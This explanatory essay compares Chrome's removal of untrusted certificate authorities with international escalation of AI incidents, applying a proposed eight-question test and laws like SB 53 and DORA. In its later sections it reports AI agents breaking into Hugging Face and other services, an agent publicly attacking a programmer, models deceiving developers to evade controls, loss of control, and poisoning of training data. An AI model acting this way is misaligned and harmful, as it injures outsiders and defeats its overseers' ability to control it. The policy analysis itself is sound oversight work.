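On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates issued after 31 July by Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecoms company, and Netlock, a Hungarian certificate authority. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives almost the same reasons as for Entrust. The affected certificates include some issued in the name of Taiwan's cabinet, so Chunghwa's link to the government did not protect it. Apple had stopped trusting a Netlock root in November 2024.

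In 2026 Google relied more on fixed rules. It scheduled the removal of three DigiCert roots for 1 July because authorities must now use separate roots for websites, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026). Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets a cut-off 90 days after Google detects a breach of this rule. Chrome notified a Spanish authority of such a breach on 10 July, according to clopez (2026), in *Firmaprofesional*. If Google detected the breach that day, the cut-off would fall on 8 October. Google can make exceptions only for authorities that had applied by 15 June to replace the root.

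These newer rules concern facts that a computer can check, such as what a certificate permits. Google still judges conduct case by case. In August it asked the Japanese authority SECOM (2026) for a public report on an alleged violation of its policy. SECOM explained that it had followed Chrome's approval procedure in one situation but had not realised that the procedure also applied in another.

### Do large authorities get more time?

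Chrome has given larger authorities more notice. The table counts from Google's first public proposal or announcement.

| Authority | Notice before Chrome rejected new certificates | Certificates issued earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec, very large | About eight months | Rejected in stages during 2018 |
| Entrust, smaller | Four and a half months | Accepted until they expired |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, small | Two months | Accepted until they expired |

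Size is only one possible explanation. Symantec's notice period includes four months of debate, and its older certificates received harsher treatment. By 2024 Chrome could reject certificates based on when a public log first recorded them, which made quick and gentle removals easier. Three removals are too few to separate these causes.

DigiCert's case is harder to judge. In May 2024, two months before the missing-underscore case, DigiCert reported that it would miss a five-day deadline for another group of certificates. Entrust lost Chrome's trust that June, but DigiCert kept it. Google's factors could explain the difference, since Google accused Entrust of six years of broken promises, while DigiCert cleared its July backlog within days. But removing DigiCert would also have been much more disruptive, and because Google gives no weights for its factors, outsiders cannot tell how much that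 mattered. They can at least compare every authority's delays and promises, because all the reports are on one public website.

Phased removal makes a browser's threat to remove a large authority more credible. Suppose an authority serves 20 per cent of websites. If the browser rejects all its certificates at once, all those websites show warnings. If the browser rejects only new certificates and 2 per cent of the authority's customers fail to switch in time, only 0.4 per cent of websites (2 per cent of 20 per cent) show warnings, spread over several months. However, the browser keeps accepting existing certificates from an authority it considers unreliable, which would be reckless after a break-in like DigiNotar's.

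Removing a certificate authority can also make the next removal harder, because an established competitor may absorb its business and grow. DigiCert took over Symantec's business, and Sectigo took over Entrust's.

### An enforcer that also competes

Google has run its own certificate authority, Google Trust Services, since 2017, and Chrome handles roughly two-thirds of web browsing. Google therefore enforces rules against its competitors. In a forum discussion started by sahsanu, in *[OffTopic] Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, one user asked whether the new authority explained Google's action against Symantec, and another thought Symantec's own failures were a more likely reason. The second explanation is more convincing because other browser makers joined in and much of the evidence was public. But Mozilla is not a fully independent check, because it has long earned most of its revenue from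 making Google the default search engine in Firefox.

Google's certificate authority, Google Trust Services, faces the same public questioning as the others. In April 2021 someone opened a Bugzilla case about its slow replies, and it published an incident report two days later (Google Trust Services, 2021). But slow replies are a minor fault, and Chrome has never had to decide whether to remove Google's own authority for a pattern of serious faults.

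In December 2026, Google made a decision that went somewhat against its own interests. Under its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys, a widely used type, on 15 March 2027. Authorities with such keys signed 27.5 per cent of the new certificates counted in November, and Google Trust Services is among the largest of them, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026). The rule concerns cryptography and applies regardless of an authority's conduct. Google could still choose a date that suited its own authority, which was already moving customers to other keys.

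Governments have begun to limit browser makers' freedom. A 2024 EU law requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from authorities that member states supervise, though it allows precautions after a security breach. Some limit is reasonable, because authorities that lose Chrome's trust have no independent regulator to appeal to. But such a limit could also let a government protect a careless authority in its own country.

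### What carries over to AI developers

A browser's threat to drop a certificate authority is effective because dropping one takes only a software update and websites can buy an equivalent certificate elsewhere. Cloud companies and app stores could similarly refuse to offer a developer's AI models. But a business that has built its products around one model cannot always replace it so easily, and a large developer can sell directly to customers. The cloud companies Amazon and Google are also major investors in Anthropic, as Microsoft is in OpenAI. Withdrawing a model from sale would not stop its developer from testing it internally, which is how the break-ins of 2026 began.

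Even less open evidence is available for AI. No public log records what AI agents do on other people's computers, and under the promises in the White House Accord, reports go to a company's own board. Developers could adopt the certificate authorities' format for public incident reports, including the timeline, the dated repairs and the duty to answer questions. They would have to withhold some details that could help attackers, as certificate authorities do when they report serious vulnerabilities to Mozilla privately. For audit periods beginning in July 2027 or later, certificate authorities will also need a detailed report on their security controls, which Mozilla can demand and will keep confidential.

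Browser makers also have their own users to protect. If a browser maker is too lenient, criminals can spy on its users, and if it is too strict, its users see warnings on harmless sites and may switch browsers. By contrast, a cloud company's customers benefit from a powerful model, while the victims of an escaped agent are often outsiders, as Hugging Face was. Platforms like Hugging Face have a stronger reason to act, but they can only shut a developer out of their own services, which would hurt the developer far less than losing Chrome hurts a certificate authority.

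## Proposed criteria for responding to AI incidents

Browser makers and certificate authorities had years of experience with faulty certificates before they settled on their current deadlines. Regulators have seen far fewer AI incidents, and most of their rules so far concern when a developer must report one. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for a later decision, when an incident calls for an international response. They test the criteria on ten incidents, which they say nobody had done before. They describe the test in a long original paper and a shorter version for a workshop in Seoul, and differences between the two versions change some of the results.

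### Eight questions and three outcomes

An assessor answers the questions in order. "Escalate" means countries need to respond together, and "alert" means they should share information or offer help. "Discard" means no international response is needed, although a national regulator may still act. The table follows the flowchart in the original paper.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Continue | Discard |
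| 2. Is the AI system within the test's scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3. Has one of three especially dangerous events occurred? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | Assess the incidents together | Assess it alone |
| 5. Has harm of a recognised kind reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate | Continue |
| 6. Does harm across borders call for international coordination? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases | Continue |
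| 7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8. Was it a near miss that could have been severe and could happen elsewhere? | Alert | Discard |

The three events in question 3 are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights; and a developer's loss of any confirmed ability to correct or stop its system. As with the diseases that countries must always report to WHO, one case of any of these is enough, even if nobody has been hurt.

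Question 4 draws on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and attacks at financial firms. Incidents form a pattern if they share a root cause and happen within a set period. This period is about 30 days for incidents involving the same model or component, and 60 days for similar uses or groups of users. It is 90 days when different models behave in the same harmful way, because reports from separate companies take longer to accumulate. The severity scale comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a research database. Question 8 draws on the practice of learning from near misses in aviation and banking.

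For question 7, the original paper defines D as the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. Assessors estimate it separately for stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, repairing the technology and restoring things like public trust. The paper also gives a formula for the total loss,

I = (C × N × D) + Cᵣ,

where C is the cost to each person or firm affected, N is their number, and Cᵣ is the cost of reaching a new normal. Suppose a corrupted model costs 2,000 firms €10,000 each, and Cᵣ is €1 million. The loss is €3 million if D is 0.1 and €13 million if D is 0.6.

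Nobody knows D at first, so assessors use the worst value that fits the early evidence. This could weaken one of the main advantages a developer has over an overseeing body. If the developer holds back its logs, the assessor keeps the value at 0.6, and the developer has to produce evidence to lower it. Assuming the worst value does not help with incidents that only the developer knows about, and it will sometimes lead governments to overreact.

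### The ten incidents

| Incident | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage, 2025 | State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against targets in several countries | Escalate |
| Deepfakes, 2026 | xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Exposed database, 2026 | Researchers found they could take over AI agents' accounts on the platform Moltbook | Alert |
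| Psychological harm, from 2025 | Many ChatGPT users showed signs of mania, psychosis or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| Defamation, 2026 | An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot, 2025 | Indian authorities stopped a suspected poison attack, with AI's role unknown | Discard |
| Military targeting, 2024 | The Israeli army reportedly used AI to pick targets with little human review | Discard |
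| School shooting, 2026 | OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about violent chats before an attack in Canada | Discard |
| Influence campaign, 2024–26 | Russian military intelligence funded linked operations in several countries | Escalate |
| Data poisoning, from 2024 | A pro-Kremlin network published articles meant to end up in AI training data | Escalate |

The test worked best on distinct, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage campaign. Both versions of the paper are inconsistent about the deepfakes and the psychological harm. They say that the severity question caught these cases once assessors looked at the incidents together, but also that neither case reached level 4 in any single category. The original adds that the real reason for escalating them was their spread across borders.

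The reason matters because the workshop version describes the outcomes more strictly. In that version, severe harm leads to escalation only if it also crosses borders, and cross-border harm below level 4 leads to an alert. Both cases should therefore have been alerts if neither reached level 4. The original flowchart, by contrast, is too broad, because confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate an incident, however minor the harm. For example, a chatbot fault that made one user in France and one in Japan lose an hour's work would qualify.

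Gomez and colleagues chose incidents that covered different kinds of risk and might expose weak points. This is a sensible way to find faults in a test, but not to measure how often the test is right. Even if it had been right on ten randomly chosen cases, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 74 per cent, because a test with that rate would get all ten right about 5 per cent of the time (0.74^10). The trial also had no separate panel to decide which incidents deserved escalation. By contrast, the study of WHO's four reporting questions used 175 events and three experts who had not seen the test's answers.

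### Waiting until somebody is hurt

Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses in current frameworks. The first is that the AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require a report only after harm has occurred, although a developer may see the danger without ever seeing the harm. For example, a developer may notice that thieves have copied a model's weights, but any attack that follows will happen on other people's computers. Gomez and colleagues propose escalating before harm is confirmed when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the effects.

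The original paper illustrates this weakness with the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but did not contact the police because the case did not meet its internal thresholds for a credible and imminent risk. Yet the paper's own test excludes this case, possibly because it is unclear whether AI contributed to the shooting at all. But an American company had the warning signs and the victims were in Canada, and the paper elsewhere lists information split between countries as a reason for an alert.

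Acting before harm occurs also means acting on more false alarms. With only three events on the list, this burden should be small. If governments added every new worry to the list, the burden would grow, and they might stop taking escalations seriously.

### Judging each incident alone

At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One image might score level 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues argue that millions of them together reach level 4 or 5. SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold applies to a single incident, and the AI Act has no method for adding incidents up. A company could therefore cause a great deal of harm through many small incidents without crossing a threshold.

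Question 4 deals with this, but a single company usually cannot answer it. A company can check whether its own model caused two incidents, but only a central body with data from many developers could spot the same behaviour in several companies' models. Some patterns do not appear in developers' data. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) reports that only national intelligence and investigative journalism revealed certain state influence campaigns. For such patterns, an international body would depend on governments with strong intelligence services, which could choose what to share and when, as the United States did with its evidence about the Syrian reactor.

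"Root cause" can also be interpreted broadly. The original paper treats flattery of users by different chatbots as a possible shared cause. By that standard, an assessor could connect very many incidents, and a member that wanted to escalate a rival's minor fault would look for a broad category to put it in.

### Numbers in California and in European finance

The third weakness is that developers cannot measure some of the legal thresholds. For example, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. To use this as a trigger, a company would have to list all those obligations, decide what would breach each one and find signs of a breach in its own data, which few engineers could do during an emergency.

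California's thresholds are clear but very high. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets DORA's much lower thresholds for a "major" incident at financial firms. The table reproduces Gomez and colleagues' figures for cost and countries.

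| | SB 53, catastrophic risk | DORA, major incident |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than 10% of a service's customers affected, or more than 100,000 |
| Money | Over $1 billion in property damage | Over €100,000 in costs and losses |
| Time | No threshold | Over 24 hours, or over two hours' downtime for critical services |
| Countries | No threshold | Two or more EU members |
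| How the criteria combine | Either figure is enough | A critical service and, normally, two thresholds |
| Repeated incidents | Not added up | Added up if they share an apparent cause and occur within six months |
| Who reports | The AI developer | The financial firm affected |

Developers must also report some incidents that fall outside California's figures. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real. The second is tampering with or theft of a model's weights, and the third is loss of control of a model, if either causes at least one death or injury. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent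 risk of death or serious injury.

The two laws still differ greatly on which incidents must be reported. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a bank with 500,000 customers and disrupts payments for 60,000 of them for 30 hours, at a cost of €5 million. The bank has to report the incident because it disrupts a critical service for more than a day and affects 12 per cent of customers. Nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, so the agent's developer would have to report the incident under SB 53 only if the agent had also deceived the developer.

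DORA's two customer thresholds, 10 per cent of customers and a fixed 100,000, adjust for the size of the firm. The percentage gives the lower threshold for a bank with fewer than a million customers, and the fixed number is lower for a larger bank. Without the fixed number, a bank with 20 million customers could disrupt payments for nearly 2 million of them without crossing the threshold. The combination works well for banks, but the percentage would be hard to apply to AI developers, because the people an escaped agent harms are often not the developer's customers. An AI body could more easily copy the fixed number, the time limit and the rule that repeated incidents are added together.

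It could also copy DORA's duty on the victim to report. A bank has its own records of an attack, so its supervisor does not have to rely on the developer's account. This duty is especially useful for break-ins, because DORA's preamble says that malicious, unauthorised access to systems supporting critical functions should always count as major. That trigger is nearly automatic, but lawyers could still dispute the word "malicious", since an AI agent that breaks in to complete a test may have no malicious purpose.

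One of DORA's thresholds is met by media coverage rather than a strict measurement, so a journalist's decision to write about a disruption can help make it "major". California can reasonably defend its high figures because its law aims at catastrophes and tries not to burden smaller companies. But under both laws, meeting these thresholds only triggers a duty to report, and reporting is a small burden compared with the harm of missing a warning. From 2027 a Californian agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but this review does not include the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

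### Harm that has no clear beginning

The last weakness is in handling ongoing, low-level harms that affect very many people. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. There is no single event to report, and because people use the model all over the world, the answer to the question about cross-border harm would always be yes. A body that followed the flowchart would have to keep escalating the same problem indefinitely, but if it made an exception, it might never look at the problem again.

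One proposal is to monitor AI incidents the way banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some losses every month and investigates when they rise above a set tolerance. An AI body would agree on categories of harm and their normal rates, then respond to abnormal increases. There may already be such an increase, since Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations found that moderate and severe signs of "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality, became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

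The choice of baseline would matter a great deal. If a body acted only when the rate rose by more than 10 per cent over the previous quarter, a rate that rose by 9 per cent every quarter would never trigger a response, even though it would almost double in two years (1.09^8 ≈ 1.99). Comparison with a fixed baseline would reveal the increase. At present each developer in effect chooses its own baseline, as the original paper points out, and a company has an interest in treating its current rate as normal.

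### Applying the test to the Hugging Face attack

Gomez and colleagues designed the test before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The table applies the original flowchart to the public facts and is not one of their results.

| Question | Likely answer | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI a cause? | Yes | Very little |
| 2. Within scope? | Yes, if the test excludes nothing | Whether to follow the AI Act's exemption for testing |
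| 3. Especially dangerous event? | Possibly, as a loss of control | Whether OpenAI had a confirmed ability to stop the agents during the attack |
| 4. Part of a pattern? | Probably | Whether other break-ins had the same root cause |
| 5. Level 4 or 5? | Unclear | Whether the harm was "substantial" (level 3) or "severe" (level 4) |
| 6. Cross-border harm? | Probably | Whether the affected customers in the EU suffered harm |
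| 7. Permanent damage abroad? | Unclear | What the agents copied or changed, and who relied on it |
| 8. Near miss? | Probably, if the case gets this far | How bad the attack could have become |

Whether the two break-ins form a pattern is one of the easier questions. An OpenAI model entered an Australian health statistics service in June, and the other break-in was in July, so they were at most 60 days apart. This puts them within the windows for similar uses and similar behaviour, but they might fall outside the 30-day window for a shared technical cause.

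Escalation seems best supported, because the attack affected customers in the EU as well as an American company, and the original flowchart requires only confirmed harm in two jurisdictions. But an honest assessor could reach any of the three outcomes. If the "affected" customers were not harmed, the case might end in an alert. If the assessor accepted that the AI Act exempts tests of unreleased models, and applied that exemption at question 2, they would discard the case before considering the harm.

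The structure of the flowchart affects how much a powerful member can gain by disputing these answers. Suppose a country has a 70 per cent chance of winning each argument over loss of control, severity and cross-border harm, independently of the others. Leaving question 7 aside, it must win all three to avoid escalation under the original flowchart, which happens 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, of the time. Under the workshop version, it must win the argument over control and at least one of the other two, which happens 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²), or about 64 per cent, of the time. Under either version, it can also avoid escalation by winning the argument about scope alone.

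### Military systems and the missing response

The original paper says its test excludes no field, but the trial discards the Israeli targeting systems because existing law exempts military use. The army reportedly applied these systems to 37,000 targets, and Gomez and colleagues estimate the harm at level 5, the highest in the trial. They ask whether the framework should refer such cases to another body, or at least record them. The AI Act excludes systems for military, defence and national security purposes, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

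These exclusions favour the states that are already hardest to hold to account. A government could exempt a dangerous system from the test by calling it military. Governments would probably refuse to join a body that could examine their weapons, so some exclusion may be necessary to attract any members. A requirement to record the incident without investigating it would be less intrusive, and would help others notice if a civilian model failed in the same way.

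For incidents that pass the test, "escalate" means that governments should coordinate, but the test sets no required measure or deadline, so each government can respond as it likes. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) reports on a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. The experts did not settle whether disclosing an incident should have automatic consequences or only add to the evidence. The report recommends emergency powers with explicit thresholds, and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop an AI system when risk passes a set level. These recommendations had notable support at the meeting, but not consensus.

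The Future Society also notes that government AI safety institutes have much of the technical expertise but cannot punish anyone, and that the regulators with that power often lack the expertise. Giving the institutes enforcement powers might not help, because companies give them access to unreleased models voluntarily and could withdraw it. The report instead proposes formal channels for the institutes to supply analysis to the regulators, who would make the decisions.

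Chatham House, a think tank in London, argues that institutions should prepare tools for particular kinds of AI crisis in advance, so that a response does not have to wait for a comprehensive treaty. This would save time during a crisis. But Chatham House accepts that governments would still decide during the crisis whether to use the tools. A powerful state could therefore block or delay a response to its own incident.

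### Breaches of a future AI treaty

Some researchers want a treaty that limits the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes two views of what would happen after a violation. In one, the treaty would work like most others, and a breach might lead to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia could each veto any measure against themselves.

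In the other view, signatories would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt AI development by withholding its key, without a vote or formal finding of breach. A veto could no longer protect a powerful violator, but any signatory could stop the others for a bad reason.

The risk of a wrongful halt depends on how many signatories must withhold their keys to cause one. Finke assumes that NATO's 32 members and China sign. If one withheld key were enough, and each of the 33 had an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly withholding its key in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful halt that year would be 1 − 0.98^33, or about 49 per cent. If a halt required two signatories to withhold their keys in the same year, the chance would fall to about 14 per cent. But a violator could then escape a justified halt by winning over 31 of the other 32 signatories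 instead of all of them. Requiring more withheld keys would make escape easier still, especially for a state with many allies.

Finke hopes for such a system but assumes that it will not exist. Governments would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke's recommended agreement would create a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. But the recommendation does not specify who would declare a breach or by what vote, so each government would be left to accuse others and defend itself, much as the United States and China are under their incident channel.

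The agreement would last five years, though any party could leave with four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government that wanted to be free of the limit could therefore refuse every proposed condition and every extension. A treaty that continued until the parties agreed to end it would instead favor governments that wanted to keep the limit, though fewer states might sign it.

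Finke thinks signatories would care most about whether a condition accurately reflects the risk, then about their sovereignty, and then about whether anyone can verify that the condition has been met. That order fits poorly with relying on reputation for enforcement. If a condition says that AI safety research has made "sufficient progress", a state can resume large training runs and claim that the condition has been met. Other governments can disagree, but the state's reputation will suffer much less than if it had broken a limit that anyone could check.

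### Staging incidents to change the count

One condition Finke considers for raising the limit on computing power is an absence of AI incidents. Governments would raise the limit if existing systems had caused little harm. Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause incidents. For example, a country behind in AI might have a reason to prolong restrictions on the leaders.

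A few staged incidents could greatly raise the chance that the limit stays in place. Suppose that it stays if there are ten or more serious incidents in a year, and that six happen on average, at random and independently. The chance of reaching ten is then about 8 per cent (using a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts). If a saboteur adds three, only seven others are needed, and the chance rises to about 39 per cent. Developers who want the limit lifted have an incentive to hide incidents, and hiding three would lower the chance from about 8 per cent to about 1 per cent.

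Finke has a more basic objection to this condition. A year with few or no incidents under restrictions would not show that development would remain safe without them, because the more capable systems that worry governments would not yet exist. Even an accurate incident count can therefore be poor evidence for the decision that depends on it.

The same kind of manipulation could affect the pattern question in Gomez and colleagues' test. A state could use a rival company's model in several small attacks within 30 days, which would then count as one larger incident with a shared technical cause. The state would gain less from this than from manipulating a treaty limit, because escalation leads only to coordination between governments. If escalation automatically halted the use of the model, states would be much more tempted to stage incidents.

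A body could refuse to count incidents that somebody caused on purpose, but it would lose much of its evidence. Finke cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, of which 211, or 57 per cent, involved malicious actors. Many of these are presumably real misuse, which a treaty would also aim to prevent. The body could instead investigate who was behind each serious incident before counting it. That would take time and skilled staff, and governments would dispute the findings, as Russia did over the chemical attacks in Syria.
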